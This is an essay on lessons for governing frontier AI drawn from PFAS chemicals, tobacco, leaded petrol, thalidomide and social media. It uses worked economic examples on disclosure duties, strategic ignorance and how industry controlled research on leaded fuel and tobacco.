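# Lessons from commercially developed hazardous technologies for governing private frontier AI

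## The five industries and the question they raise for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and sell access to them. These developers also run most of the tests for dangerous abilities and decide how much of the results to publish, so they tend to know more about the hazards than the governments that might want to regulate them.

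Like frontier AI developers, chemical manufacturers, tobacco companies, car and oil companies, drug makers and social media platforms developed products at their own expense and sold them widely. They were usually better placed than anyone else to find out what harm the products did. Governments eventually acted, sometimes within two years of the first warning and sometimes after half a century. This history bears on how the public can control the hazards of frontier AI when the companies selling it hold most of the evidence.

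Economists call this information asymmetry. The firm knows more about its product's hazards than buyers, the public or the regulator do, much as the seller of a used car knows about faults the buyer can't see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested in 2024, argued that regulation suffers when companies have privileged information about risks and keep their internal research closed.

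### What the firms sold and what harm it did

Per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, or PFAS, are synthetic industrial chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down in the environment or in the body. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (Grandjean, 2026) dates DuPont's Teflon brand to 1949 and 3M's Scotchgard to 1956. The two most widely used early compounds were PFOA and PFOS. Half of the PFOS in a person's blood is still there after about five years. In 2022, the US National Academies found sufficient evidence to link PFAS with kidney cancer, high cholesterol, weaker antibody responses and reduced growth in fetuses and infants. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates PFAS.

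Cigarettes cause lung cancer and heart disease. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, found that the death rate was 52% higher among smokers. Ten years later, the US Surgeon General formally tied smoking to lung cancer. A handful of large companies made most of the cigarettes that Americans smoked. No federal agency had general authority over cigarettes until 2009, when Congress gave that authority to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

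Tetraethyl lead is a petrol additive that stops engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that reduces an engine's power. Researchers at General Motors discovered the effect in December 1921. They had found other additives that worked, some of them technically better, but lead was cheap. A penny's worth treated a gallon, according to Kovarik (2005) in *ETHYL*. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell it, with DuPont as a partner in production, and between 1930 and 1976 about 90% of American petrol contained it. According to the review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, the additive caused lower intelligence and disordered behaviour in millions of children, and early deaths from heart and kidney disease in adults. The US Public Health Service investigated it in the 1920s and allowed it, and the EPA regulated it half a century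 later.

Unlike the other products, most prescription drugs do far more good than harm. Pharmaceutical companies develop the drugs, run or pay for most of the trials, and submit the results to a regulator, such as the FDA in the United States. The best-known disaster is thalidomide, a sedative that the West German firm Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957. It damaged the limbs and organs of some 10,000 children before birth.

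Social media companies charge users nothing and make their money from advertising, so they earn more when people stay longer. American states accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of hiding or playing down harm to minors, and Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. Researchers still disagree about how much the platforms harm the average teenager. Britain made its communications regulator, Ofcom, responsible for regulating the platforms in 2023, while in the United States much of the pressure has come from state attorneys general.

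### Dates and lags

The lag is the time between the first credible warning of a hazard and the first binding rule against it. Prescription drugs have no single hazard, so thalidomide is the example. The rules are American except for social media.

| Industry | First credible outside warning | Earliest known internal evidence | First binding national rule | End or large fall of the hazard | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
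| Industrial chemicals (PFAS) | 1968: unexplained fluorine in human blood | 1961: enlarged livers in rats | 2002: notice to the EPA before new production or import | US production of PFOS ended by 2002, PFOA by 2015; PFOS in American blood down more than 85% by 2018–2019 | 34 years |
| Cigarettes | 1950: studies linking smoking to lung cancer | 1954 at the latest: the companies' own research | 1966: warning on packs | No end; smoking among US adults fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022 | 16 years |
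| Tetraethyl lead in petrol | 1922: letter to the Public Health Service | 1923: first deaths of plant workers | 1973: EPA limits on lead in petrol | 1986 in the United States; 2021 worldwide, for cars | 51 years |
| Prescription drugs (thalidomide) | 1960: published letter on nerve damage | 1959: reports of nerve damage to the manufacturer | 1962: stricter US drug law | Withdrawal from sale, starting in late 1961 | 2 years |
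| Social media (harm to minors) | 2011: report by American paediatricians | 2019: Instagram's research on teenage girls | 2021 in China, 2023 in Britain | No large fall yet | 10 to 12 years |

Several of these dates are open to argument, especially those for PFAS. In 1968 the researcher Donald Taves reported in *Nature* that human blood serum contained fluorine that drinking water and food could not explain. Grandjean treats this as the first public sign that the general population was carrying such compounds, but Taves had not shown that the exposure harmed anyone. Counting instead from the late 1980s, when researchers wrote that PFOA "may represent a severe health risk", shortens the lag to about 14 years.

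The internal dates come from company papers. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, analysed 39 documents that a lawyer had obtained by suing DuPont. In one from 1961, DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that agents used in making Teflon enlarged the livers of rats even at low doses. In another from 1970, an employee at a DuPont plant noted that the company's laboratory had found PFOA "highly toxic when inhaled". Gaber and colleagues put the industry's knowledge at least 21 years ahead of the public's in one figure and 40 years ahead in another. The longer gap appears to run from the 1970 note to about 2011, when a science panel that DuPont had to fund under a legal settlement linked PFOA to human disease. Neither figure measures how long regulation took.

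EPA's *Perfluoroalkyl Sulfonates; Significant New Use Rule* (2002) only required companies to give the agency 90 days' notice before making or importing any of 13 chemicals. A second rule that December covered 75 more. According to the EPA, 3M had been voluntarily phasing out PFOS since 2000, so the rules mostly kept other companies from starting up again. If a binding rule must limit what people ingest, the lag would be 56 years, because Jones (2026), in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, dates the first national limits on PFAS in drinking water to April 2024. Water suppliers have until 2029 to comply, and Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records an EPA proposal of May 2026 to move the deadline for PFOA and PFOS to 2031. PFOS levels in people's blood had already fallen before the limits were set, by more than 85% between 1999–2000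 and 2018–2019 as production declined, according to the federal health agency ATSDR.

The dispute over leaded petrol is about what counts as a warning. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), found a private letter of October 1922 in which William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, told the Public Health Service that the additive was "a serious menace to the public health". The public heard a similar warning in April 1925, when the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in a speech that leaded petrol would be almost everywhere before the public and the government recognised the danger. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the speech at length. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* counts 50 to 70 years from 1925 to the phase-out in the United States and then Europe.

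New York City and several states banned leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the bans did not last. The EPA first proposed a national, health-based rule on 23 February 1972, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, and adopted one the following year. In 1986 it imposed a very low limit, which Type Investigations (2000) and many other accounts describe as the American ban, but the outright ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. By 2000 the average American's blood lead had fallen by more than 75%.

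For cigarettes, the period between evidence and regulation could start earlier, in 1939, when the German physician Franz Hermann Müller published a study linking smoking to lung cancer. It could also end later, because the 1966 rule required only a single line on the pack saying that smoking may be hazardous, and left the companies free to sell and advertise as before. A ban on broadcast advertising followed in 1971.

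Lawmakers deserve slightly less credit than the short lag for thalidomide suggests, because Grünenthal had withdrawn the drug before Congress acted. However, American law had required drug companies to submit safety evidence before sale since 1938, and the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market. The United States therefore already had a rule covering this hazard when the first warning appeared, and one could fairly call its lag zero.

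The social media dates deserve the least weight, because a lag is hard to interpret while the size of the harm is still in dispute. The American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in 2011, but other researchers thought the evidence was weak. From 2021, China's revised law on minors required social networks to offer time limits for children. Britain's Online Safety Act followed in 2023.

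Only some of the firms knew of the dangers before outsiders did. 3M and DuPont knew many years earlier. Outside scientists published the main findings on cigarettes in 1950. Bommasani and colleagues describe how in 1954 the manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty while the research they funded in private confirmed the danger. Outsiders also warned General Motors about leaded petrol before the first sale. Kovarik lists letters from scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale, and from a German chemist who had worked with the compound for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". Information asymmetry therefore covers at least two situations. A firm may be withholding a finding, or it may be the only party with the money, materials and access to make one.

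### Terms for the problem and its remedies

An externality is a harm that falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. Lead in exhaust fumes harmed children who lived on busy streets, and PFAS in a river harms the town downstream. Cigarettes fit less well because the smoker bears most of the harm. Better information helps buyers protect themselves, but it does little for bystanders, who can't avoid the harm by refusing to buy the product.

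A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to report hazards, test results or incidents to a regulator or the public. In many places, for example, the seller of a house must tell the buyer about past flooding. Premarket approval is stricter, because the firm may not sell a product until a public body has accepted the evidence for it, just as a new lift may not carry passengers until an inspector has passed it.

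The burden of proof determines whether a firm must show that its product is safe or a regulator must show that it is dangerous. Where the burden falls can decide the outcome. In a dispute over a rental deposit, the tenant usually gets the money back if the landlord must prove that the tenant broke a window, but usually loses it if the tenant must prove that the window was already broken. Drug companies carry the burden before they can sell a medicine. Gaber and colleagues blame part of the PFAS story on the fact that American law did not put the same burden on chemical companies.

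Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. For example, if the taxi owners in a town pay for the councillors' election campaigns and the council then refuses every application for a new taxi licence, the owners have captured the council. It would not be capture if the council had refused the licences because it misjudged the traffic.

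### Why people compare these industries with frontier AI

When governments developed dangerous technologies themselves, they could consult their own experts. During the Second World War the United States built laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge for its nuclear programme, and officials who wanted to know what a weapon could do asked scientists who worked for the government. Private firms took part (DuPont built and ran the first plutonium reactors at Hanford), but under contract and military direction. People often propose nuclear governance as a model for AI. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks it might suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor and control. Those conditions don't cover who holds the expertise, and in frontier AI the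 developers hold most of it.

Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, employ specialists to test frontier models. But the institute depends largely on the access developers give it, which in one respect puts it in a worse position than older regulators. A public chemist could buy a gallon of petrol or a coated frying pan and test it in a laboratory, whereas a public tester can question a released model as any customer can but needs the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model or see how the company trained it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough computing power can study them, but many of the most capable models are closed.

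Bommasani and colleagues conclude that AI companies have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks, and they themselves draw much of their evidence on dangerous capabilities from company documents. In February 2025 OpenAI rated the risk from its models as medium for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for autonomous action. Anthropic said in the same month that its next model might well need stricter safeguards against weapons misuse, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. These companies volunteered the information, whereas DuPont's rat studies became public only through a lawsuit. Bommasani and colleagues also caution against assuming that AI companies share the motives of tobacco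 companies. Still, outsiders had little means of checking whether the ratings were right or what the companies had left out.

Government laboratories often existed as the older industries grew, but they lacked data, materials or independence. Gaber and colleagues note that researchers had trouble tracing PFOA through the body until at least 1990 because nobody sold a radioactively labelled version of the compound. The US Bureau of Mines studied leaded exhaust in the 1920s, but General Motors funded the work, and the contract eventually gave the Ethyl Corporation a say over publication.

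The Public Health Service had a suitable laboratory too. When Clark's letter arrived in October 1922, the Assistant Surgeon General suggested that the service's Division of Chemistry and Pharmacology investigate. Rosner and Markowitz recount that the division's director objected that the work might take a year and would be of little practical use, and advised relying on the industry for the data. The Surgeon General then asked DuPont what the companies knew about the danger to the public. Thomas Midgley, who had led the discovery at General Motors, replied that they had given the matter very serious thought, although "no actual experimental data has been taken". The petrol went on sale in February 1923.

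## Why a firm may choose not to test for harm, or not to tell

General Motors sold leaded petrol without testing the danger to the public, while DuPont tested its Teflon chemicals and kept what it found to itself. Economists study both choices by asking what a firm stands to earn from each. One of their best-known results suggests that firms rarely gain by keeping quiet, but it holds only under conditions that many hazardous products do not meet.

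### When buyers take silence as bad news

Suppose ten makers of child car seats each know their own seat's crash-test score, with one seat at each score from 1 to 10, and each can publish the score with proof. If nobody publishes, buyers can only assume the average, 5.5, so every maker with a score of 6 or more gains by publishing. Buyers then know that the remaining seats score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so the makers with a 4 or a 5 publish too. The maker with a 3 publishes next, then the maker with a 2. Only the maker of the worst seat gains nothing by publishing, and by then buyers can work out its score anyway.

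*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who may withhold data about a product but can't lie about it. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that the missing data are very bad. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything. Economists call this result unravelling, and Sanford Grossman also published a version of it in 1981. On this reasoning, a disclosure law would be a waste of money, because firms would publish without one.

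In practice firms often keep quiet. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the result:

- Sellers know the quality of their own products.
- Disclosure costs them nothing.
- Buyers know what range of quality is on the market.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality.
- Buyers all have the same tastes.
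- Quality runs along a single scale from bad to good.
- Rival sellers do not adjust their disclosures to each other's.

When a hazard is hidden, the seller may not know of it, and buyers can't tell whether the seller knows. Few people who bought non-stick pans in the 1970s knew that DuPont had done rat studies, so few can have wondered why it had not published them. Even a small share of over-optimistic buyers weakens a seller's incentive to disclose, according to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*. A firm may also fear that its disclosure will change what buyers believe about the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this fear to explain why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to publicise long-term harm, even though some cigarettes may have been less harmful than others.

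Buyers find it harder to check a seller's claims when harm is delayed. A driver can tell within a few miles whether a petrol stops engine knock, but not whether it will harm children over the next decade. Milgrom's salesman could not misreport the facts, but a firm selling a slow poison can reassure buyers for years before anyone proves it wrong.

Harm to third parties undermines the assumption that buyers will pay for improvements. A driver who knew that leaded exhaust harmed other people's children might still not pay more for cleaner petrol, and the manufacturer would then lose nothing by staying silent about the harm.

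### What a firm earns by testing

Suppose a firm earns 100 from an untested product. A test would cost 2 and have a one-in-five chance of finding a hazard. The firm would earn 105 if it could advertise a clean result, but only 10 if the public learned of a hazard.

If the firm may hide a bad result, and silence still earns 100, then testing brings in on average:

0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 102

This is better than 100, so the firm tests, advertises a clean result and hides a bad one. Now suppose the law requires the firm to publish whatever it finds:

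0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 84

The firm can still earn 100 by not testing, so it does not test. Under the disclosure law, the public still does not learn about the hazard, and now the firm does not either. Of these simple rules, only requiring the firm both to test and to publish makes the hazard public.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models the general case, in which each firm can pay to learn how harmful its product is and testing costs some firms more than others. A firm always gains less from testing if it must publish the result, so fewer firms test. A duty to disclose helps consumers if they would lose more from results hidden under voluntary disclosure than from the tests firms no longer run, and hurts them if they would lose less. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for predicting which loss is larger.

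Their buyers are warier than the ones in the example. A buyer who knows that one product in five is hazardous should not treat an untested product as almost as good as a clean one. If earnings fall in proportion to the risk, an untested product should earn 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 10 = 86.

The numbers change again when buyers suspect that some silent firms are hiding a hazard. Take 100 firms, of which 50 can test at a cost of 2 and the other 50 would pay 30. With no duty to publish, only the first 50 test. About 40 of them get a clean result and advertise it, while ten find a hazard and say nothing. Buyers cannot tell these ten from the 50 firms that never tested, ten of which also sell a hazardous product. One in three of the 60 silent firms therefore sells a dangerous product, and a silent firm earns about 73.

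A firm with a bad result would still much rather earn 73 than 10, so it stays silent, and buyers can't tell it apart from the firms that honestly don't know. This is why silence persists here when it did not for the car seats. The honest firms would like to prove that they never tested, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could confirm it. If all 100 firms could test for 2, and buyers knew this, buyers would take silence as proof of a hazard, and every firm would do best to test.

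Buyers' distrust of silent firms makes testing more attractive. A firm with a cheap test earns about 97 on average if it tests and 73 if it doesn't. Under a duty to publish, however, buyers who trust the law have no reason to suspect that a silent firm is hiding anything. A firm then earns 86 by staying silent and 84 by testing and publishing, so no firm tests. Without the duty, buyers would at least have learned that 40 of the products were safe, though they don't learn which products are dangerous in either case.

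Here the firms stop testing because the test costs slightly more than it is worth to them. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm usually gains something from testing even when it must disclose the results, because it can adjust its price to what it learns, so firms would still run very cheap tests. But the firm captures only part of the benefit. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the test is worth half as much to the firm as to society. The gap would presumably be larger if the product harmed bystanders, whom the model leaves out.

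Polinsky and Shavell accept that a disclosure duty would be clearly desirable if the government could also control testing perfectly. But to do that, regulators would have to know which tests to require. American rules, for example, required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and required mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

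### When ignorance protects a firm in court

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to test for a hazard because knowing about it would be costly. Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American liability law encouraged this. A person who blamed a chemical for a cancer had to produce scientific research linking the two, but often only the manufacturer was in a good position to do that research. Without it the case would probably fail, so a manufacturer that tested risked giving the victim's lawyer the missing evidence. Courts also did not reliably protect manufacturers that had tested thoroughly.

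Regulation could also discourage testing. A company that reported a worrying result to the EPA could expect a demand for more tests or a long argument about restrictions. It could avoid this by not testing, since it would then have no result to report.

Suppose the firm eventually pays 60 in damages for a hazard it has not disclosed, but avoids them if it publishes the hazard in time. If courts hold the firm liable only for hazards it knew about, testing and hiding a bad result brings in 102 − 0.2 × 60 = 90. Not testing still brings in 100, so the firm stops testing. If courts also hold it liable for hazards it should have known about, not testing brings in only 88, and the firm goes back to testing and hiding. It publishes a bad result only if the damages are more than the 90 in sales it loses by publishing.

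| Rule | Does not test | Tests and publishes everything | Tests and hides a bad result | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, and buyers trust silence | 100 | 84 | 102 | Test and hide |
| Duty to publish any results | 100 | 84 | Illegal | Don't test |
| Damages of 60 for known hazards only | 100 | 84 | 90 | Don't test |
| Damages of 60, including hazards the firm should have known | 88 | 84 | 90 | Test and hide |
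| Damages of 100, including hazards the firm should have known | 80 | 84 | 82 | Test and publish |
| Duty to test and publish | Illegal | 84 | Illegal | Test and publish |

These damages are averages over all cases, including those the victims lose or never bring. If victims win one time in ten, the firm will publish only if it expects to pay more than 900 when it loses. Secret settlements, in which the firm pays a victim to keep quiet, can also keep the evidence from later victims.

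Polinsky and Shavell are more optimistic about strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful. Buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, so they don't care whether the firm has to disclose it. The firm still wants to know the risk so that it can set a price that covers the damages. Ordinary negligence law adds no incentive to test in their model, because courts look only at how carefully the firm made the product, not at whether it should have tested more.

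Wagner criticized an earlier paper by Shavell for assuming that victims could get the evidence from somewhere else, and her criticism applies here too. In the example, suppose damages are 100 but victims win only a tenth as often when the firm has done no research. Not testing then earns the firm 98, against 84 for testing and publishing, so it is again the more profitable choice. Wagner seems right about diseases with many possible causes, such as most cancers. Her argument is weaker, as she acknowledged, for injuries that appear at once and for rare ones that point to a single product. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), she proposed that liability rules should require companies to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

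### How much anyone knew about common chemicals

If companies often profit from not knowing whether their products cause harm, we would expect most products that can legally be sold untested to be untested. EPA's *Data Collection and Development on High Production Volume (HPV) Chemicals* (2000) describes a check, completed in April 1998, of 2,863 organic chemicals that companies made in or imported into the United States in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. Agency staff searched 11 public databases for six basic kinds of information: the effects of a single dose, the effects of repeated doses, harm to reproduction and development, genetic damage, harm to wildlife, and what happens to the chemical in the environment.

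EPA staff found a full set of test results for only 7% of the chemicals and none for 43%. The chemical industry's trade association reached similar conclusions two months later, so a poor search by the EPA is unlikely to explain the gaps.

However, the study counted only public data, so it could not distinguish tests that were never done from tests that were never published. Some evidence came from a voluntary programme that the EPA launched the same year, in which companies agreed to supply the missing information. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had started the programme partly because it lacked information on existing chemicals, and that the law left the agency with most of the cost and work of obtaining such data. According to EPA's *Status Report on the High Production Volume (HPV) Challenge Program* (2001), 1,067 of the 1,830 studies in the companies'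 first 46 plans had never been published.

Much of the gap therefore existed because companies had not made their studies public. They were not necessarily hiding 1,067 hazards, since many of the studies may have found nothing that a journal would print. Many tests had also never been done. Excluding one plan that covered 161 petroleum gases, companies could answer about 48% of the questions about human health from existing studies. For another 42%, they estimated the answer from similar chemicals or argued that no test was necessary, and for 9% they proposed new tests.

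Wagner compares industries using a 1984 study by the US National Research Council. The council found no toxicity information for about a quarter of drugs and their inactive ingredients, which the law generally required companies to test before sale, and for around 80% of industrial chemicals, which had no general testing requirement. The comparison fits the idea that companies test when they have to, although drug companies also have to study their products closely to find out whether they work.

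Some of this ignorance was not strategic. Wagner reports that testing one chemical for cancer and birth defects cost between $300,000 and $700,000 in 1982, and competitors selling the same chemical could use the results for free. She also cites a study of nine companies, which found that work on a product was so divided that managers could wrongly assume someone else had tested it. Managers who put off a test could expect to have left their posts before any harm appeared. An outsider who finds a test missing usually can't tell which of these reasons explains it.

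### What AI developers have reason to test

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers run many evaluations and publish many of the results. Unlike most chemical companies, they can make money from the scores. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that customers use published scores to judge abilities they can't easily assess themselves, and investors use them to decide where to put their money.

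AI developers do have reasons to test for harm. A bank that wants to use an AI system for customer service will ask whether strangers can trick the system into revealing customers' account details. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take if a model has certain capabilities, and they can't follow these frameworks without testing. Researchers who care about safety may refuse to work for a company that doesn't test its models. The damage to a developer's reputation from a serious accident could also far outweigh the expense of testing.

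Testing is also more useful when the firm can repair what it finds. Suppose the firm in the worked example can fix the hazard for 10 and then sell the product as clean for 105. Testing now brings in 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 95 − 2 = 101. The firm will test, even if it has to publish the result, as long as the repair costs less than 15. AI developers can often reduce a problem with further training or a filter, which gives them a reason to look for it.

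This reasoning also suggests that developers have least reason to test for two kinds of problems. The first is harm that falls on people who are not customers, or that builds up slowly, such as a loss of skills among people who rely on a model at work. The second is problems that a developer could fix only by delaying the model or withdrawing a popular feature. A developer may also choose a weak evaluation because it can miss a dangerous ability that a determined user would find, and still let the developer report finding nothing.

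The evidence only partly fits this theory. Help with biological weapons would mostly harm people who are not customers, yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all test for it, and in early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published unfavorable findings about their models. Perhaps the companies expect regulators and the public to blame them for a disaster even if their customers would not. Slow harms would be a fairer test of the theory because they would be much harder to trace to one company.

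Dave and colleagues simulated the market on a computer, and late in each run the evaluations gave safety less weight than users needed. This is weak evidence about real developers, because the researchers chose the weights themselves. They also assumed that a developer's published score never falls. The EPA's voluntary programme eventually made more than a thousand unpublished chemical studies public, but outsiders have no comparable count of unpublished AI evaluations.

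Competition can lead a firm to skip a test, because testing takes time as well as money. In the original example, testing and hiding brought in 102 and not testing brought in 100. If the test delays the product by a month, and rivals take customers worth more than 2 during that month, the firm will skip the test even though it could have hidden a bad result. AI developers release new models often enough for a month's delay to matter. This gives them a reason to prefer quick automated evaluations to studies that follow human users for months, unless they can run the slow studies while still training the model.

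*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition pushes developers to improve capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work, although it doesn't measure how much. It also points to a possible remedy in existing American law. In a 1932 case, a court ruled that it was negligent for a tugboat to have no working radio receiver, even though this was normal at the time, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could find a developer negligent for leaving out a cheap evaluation, even if none of its rivals ran it.

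That would help only if the victims could show that the missing test mattered. A legal duty on all developers to run the same evaluation would address the race more directly, because no developer would lose customers to a rival that had skipped it. The duty would also need to cover models that are not yet on sale. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods before releasing them, and during that time there are no buyers who might become suspicious when a developer reports no test results.

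## How firms controlled the research on leaded fuel and tobacco

A firm that fears bad news about its product can skip tests, but it can also fund the research that everyone else relies on, and so influence which questions scientists ask, how long they study them and what they publish. The makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes did this for decades and rarely needed anyone to falsify results.

### The Bureau of Mines contract and the Bayway deaths

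By 1923 General Motors and DuPont realised that few people would believe the companies' own safety study. Rosner and Markowitz report that they turned instead to the US Bureau of Mines. General Motors paid for the study, and the Bureau supplied the laboratories and the government's good name. The company asked the Bureau not to issue its usual progress reports, because newspapers might print "scare headlines". Bureau staff wrote "ethyl", the trade name, instead of "lead" in letters to each other, in case a letter leaked.

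The first contract, from September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 General Motors added a clause requiring the Bureau to send it every manuscript before publication for "comment and criticism". Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation asked to add the word "approval", and the Bureau agreed, which allowed a private company to stop the US government from publishing its own research. The companies exempted good news from the ban on early publicity. In July, General Motors' director of research had already told the American Medical Association that the study would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

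Five of the 49 workers who processed tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey died between 26 and 30 October 1924. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. A supervisor told reporters that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Journalists and labour activists then uncovered earlier deaths at a General Motors site in Ohio and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. *The New York Times* counted more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at Deepwater in two years. Workers there called the plant "the House of the Butterflies" because their poisoned colleagues snatched at imaginary insects.

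The Bureau released its preliminary findings the day after the fifth Bayway worker died. Its staff had found no lead poisoning in animals exposed to exhaust and thought dangerous amounts of lead were unlikely to build up in the streets. The workers had handled the concentrated liquid, not breathed exhaust, so their deaths did not refute the findings, but they did draw attention to the study's weaknesses. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, called the report inadequate. Yandell Henderson of Yale objected to the source of the study's funding and said the experimental conditions could not answer the real question.

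The companies also had a less visible ally in Emery Hayhurst, a respected specialist at the Ohio Department of Health. He advised the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group that opposed leaded petrol, while working as a consultant for the Ethyl Corporation. He secretly passed the group's criticisms to federal officials so they could prepare a reply. He also wrote an editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that cited reports of "complete safety". The journal printed it unsigned, so readers could take it for the profession's view.

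### The conference of May 1925 and the seven-month study

Under pressure from public health experts, the Surgeon General brought all the parties together in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that the country needed to save petroleum. *Ethyl lead gas history* rejects as false the industry's claim that it had no alternative. Henderson and Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead poisoning, wanted to keep leaded petrol out of general use. Most of the public health officials thought it unfair to ban a useful product without proof of harm.

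Opponents of leaded petrol seemed to have won when the company suspended sales and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of eminent university scientists. The committee studied 252 people, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati. They included 77 drivers who had used leaded petrol for about two years and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it. The comparison groups were 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who used unleaded petrol, and 61 factory workers with heavy exposure to lead dust.

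A study like this could detect a fast-acting poison but had little chance of detecting a slow one. Suppose leaded petrol made one worker in 100 visibly ill within two years. The chance that none of the 134 exposed drivers and garage workers fell ill would be 0.99 to the power of 134, or about 26%. Even if one or two fell ill, the committee could hardly have told them apart from people with some other illness. The study would have missed any effect that took ten years to appear. The committee also studied no children, who turned out to be most at risk.

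Seven months after the conference, the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, as long as regulations controlled its sale and use. It warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease, even from the slight build-up of lead it had observed in people's bodies, and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research. The government never carried out the follow-up studies. Instead, the Ethyl Corporation paid for them and chose its own scientist, Robert Kehoe, to run them. Kehoe argued that the studies should not continue "at public expense" when the industry could pay for them, and in 1928 he reported no evidence of a hazard.

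### Kehoe's rule

Kehoe was a young physician at the University of Cincinnati when General Motors hired him in 1924. He became the Ethyl Corporation's chief medical adviser the following year and kept the post until he retired. From 1930 he also directed a university laboratory funded by General Motors, DuPont and the Ethyl Corporation. At the 1925 conference he had promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that it was actually dangerous, but argued that until then nobody should give up such a valuable product because of mere opinions. Historians call this position the Kehoe rule.

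The rule has some appeal, since people can raise suspicions about almost any new product and many of the suspicions turn out to be wrong. It might work tolerably well if many independent scientists were looking for harm. Suppose a product is in fact harmful, and ten laboratories each run a study with a 30% chance of detecting the harm. The chance that at least one of them detects it is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

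Now suppose the manufacturer pays for nine of the ten studies and prefers short ones on healthy adults, each with only a 2% chance of detecting the harm. The chance falls to:

1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.7 = 42%

If the manufacturer can also veto publication of its own nine studies, the public has to rely on the one independent laboratory and has a 30% chance of learning about the harm. If that laboratory loses its funding, the chance falls to zero. This can happen even if every scientist is honest and every published result is correct. The rule fails because it treats a lack of evidence as a sign of safety, while the firm that profits from that lack controls how much evidence there is. The firm also has no reason to hurry, since it keeps selling the product in the meantime.

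Companies paid for almost all the American research on leaded petrol, and most of the money went to Robert Kehoe. He taught that some lead in the human body was natural and that low levels did no harm. Few scientists seriously challenged him until the geochemist Clair Patterson did so in 1965. A year later, Kehoe told a Senate hearing that his laboratory had been the only source of new information on the subject. He may well have believed his own conclusions, since companies that can choose which scientists to fund can pick one who sincerely agrees with them.

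### The Frank Statement

The cigarette companies started from a weaker position, because outside scientists had already published evidence against them. In December 1953, the heads of the largest American manufacturers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York with Hill & Knowlton, the country's most influential public relations firm. Its founder, John Hill, had quit smoking for his health a decade earlier. Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* reports that Hill's team thought it shortsighted to attack researchers personally or declare cigarettes safe. People distrusted advertising as self-interested but saw science as impartial, so the firm advised the companies to take control of the science. It began looking for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer.

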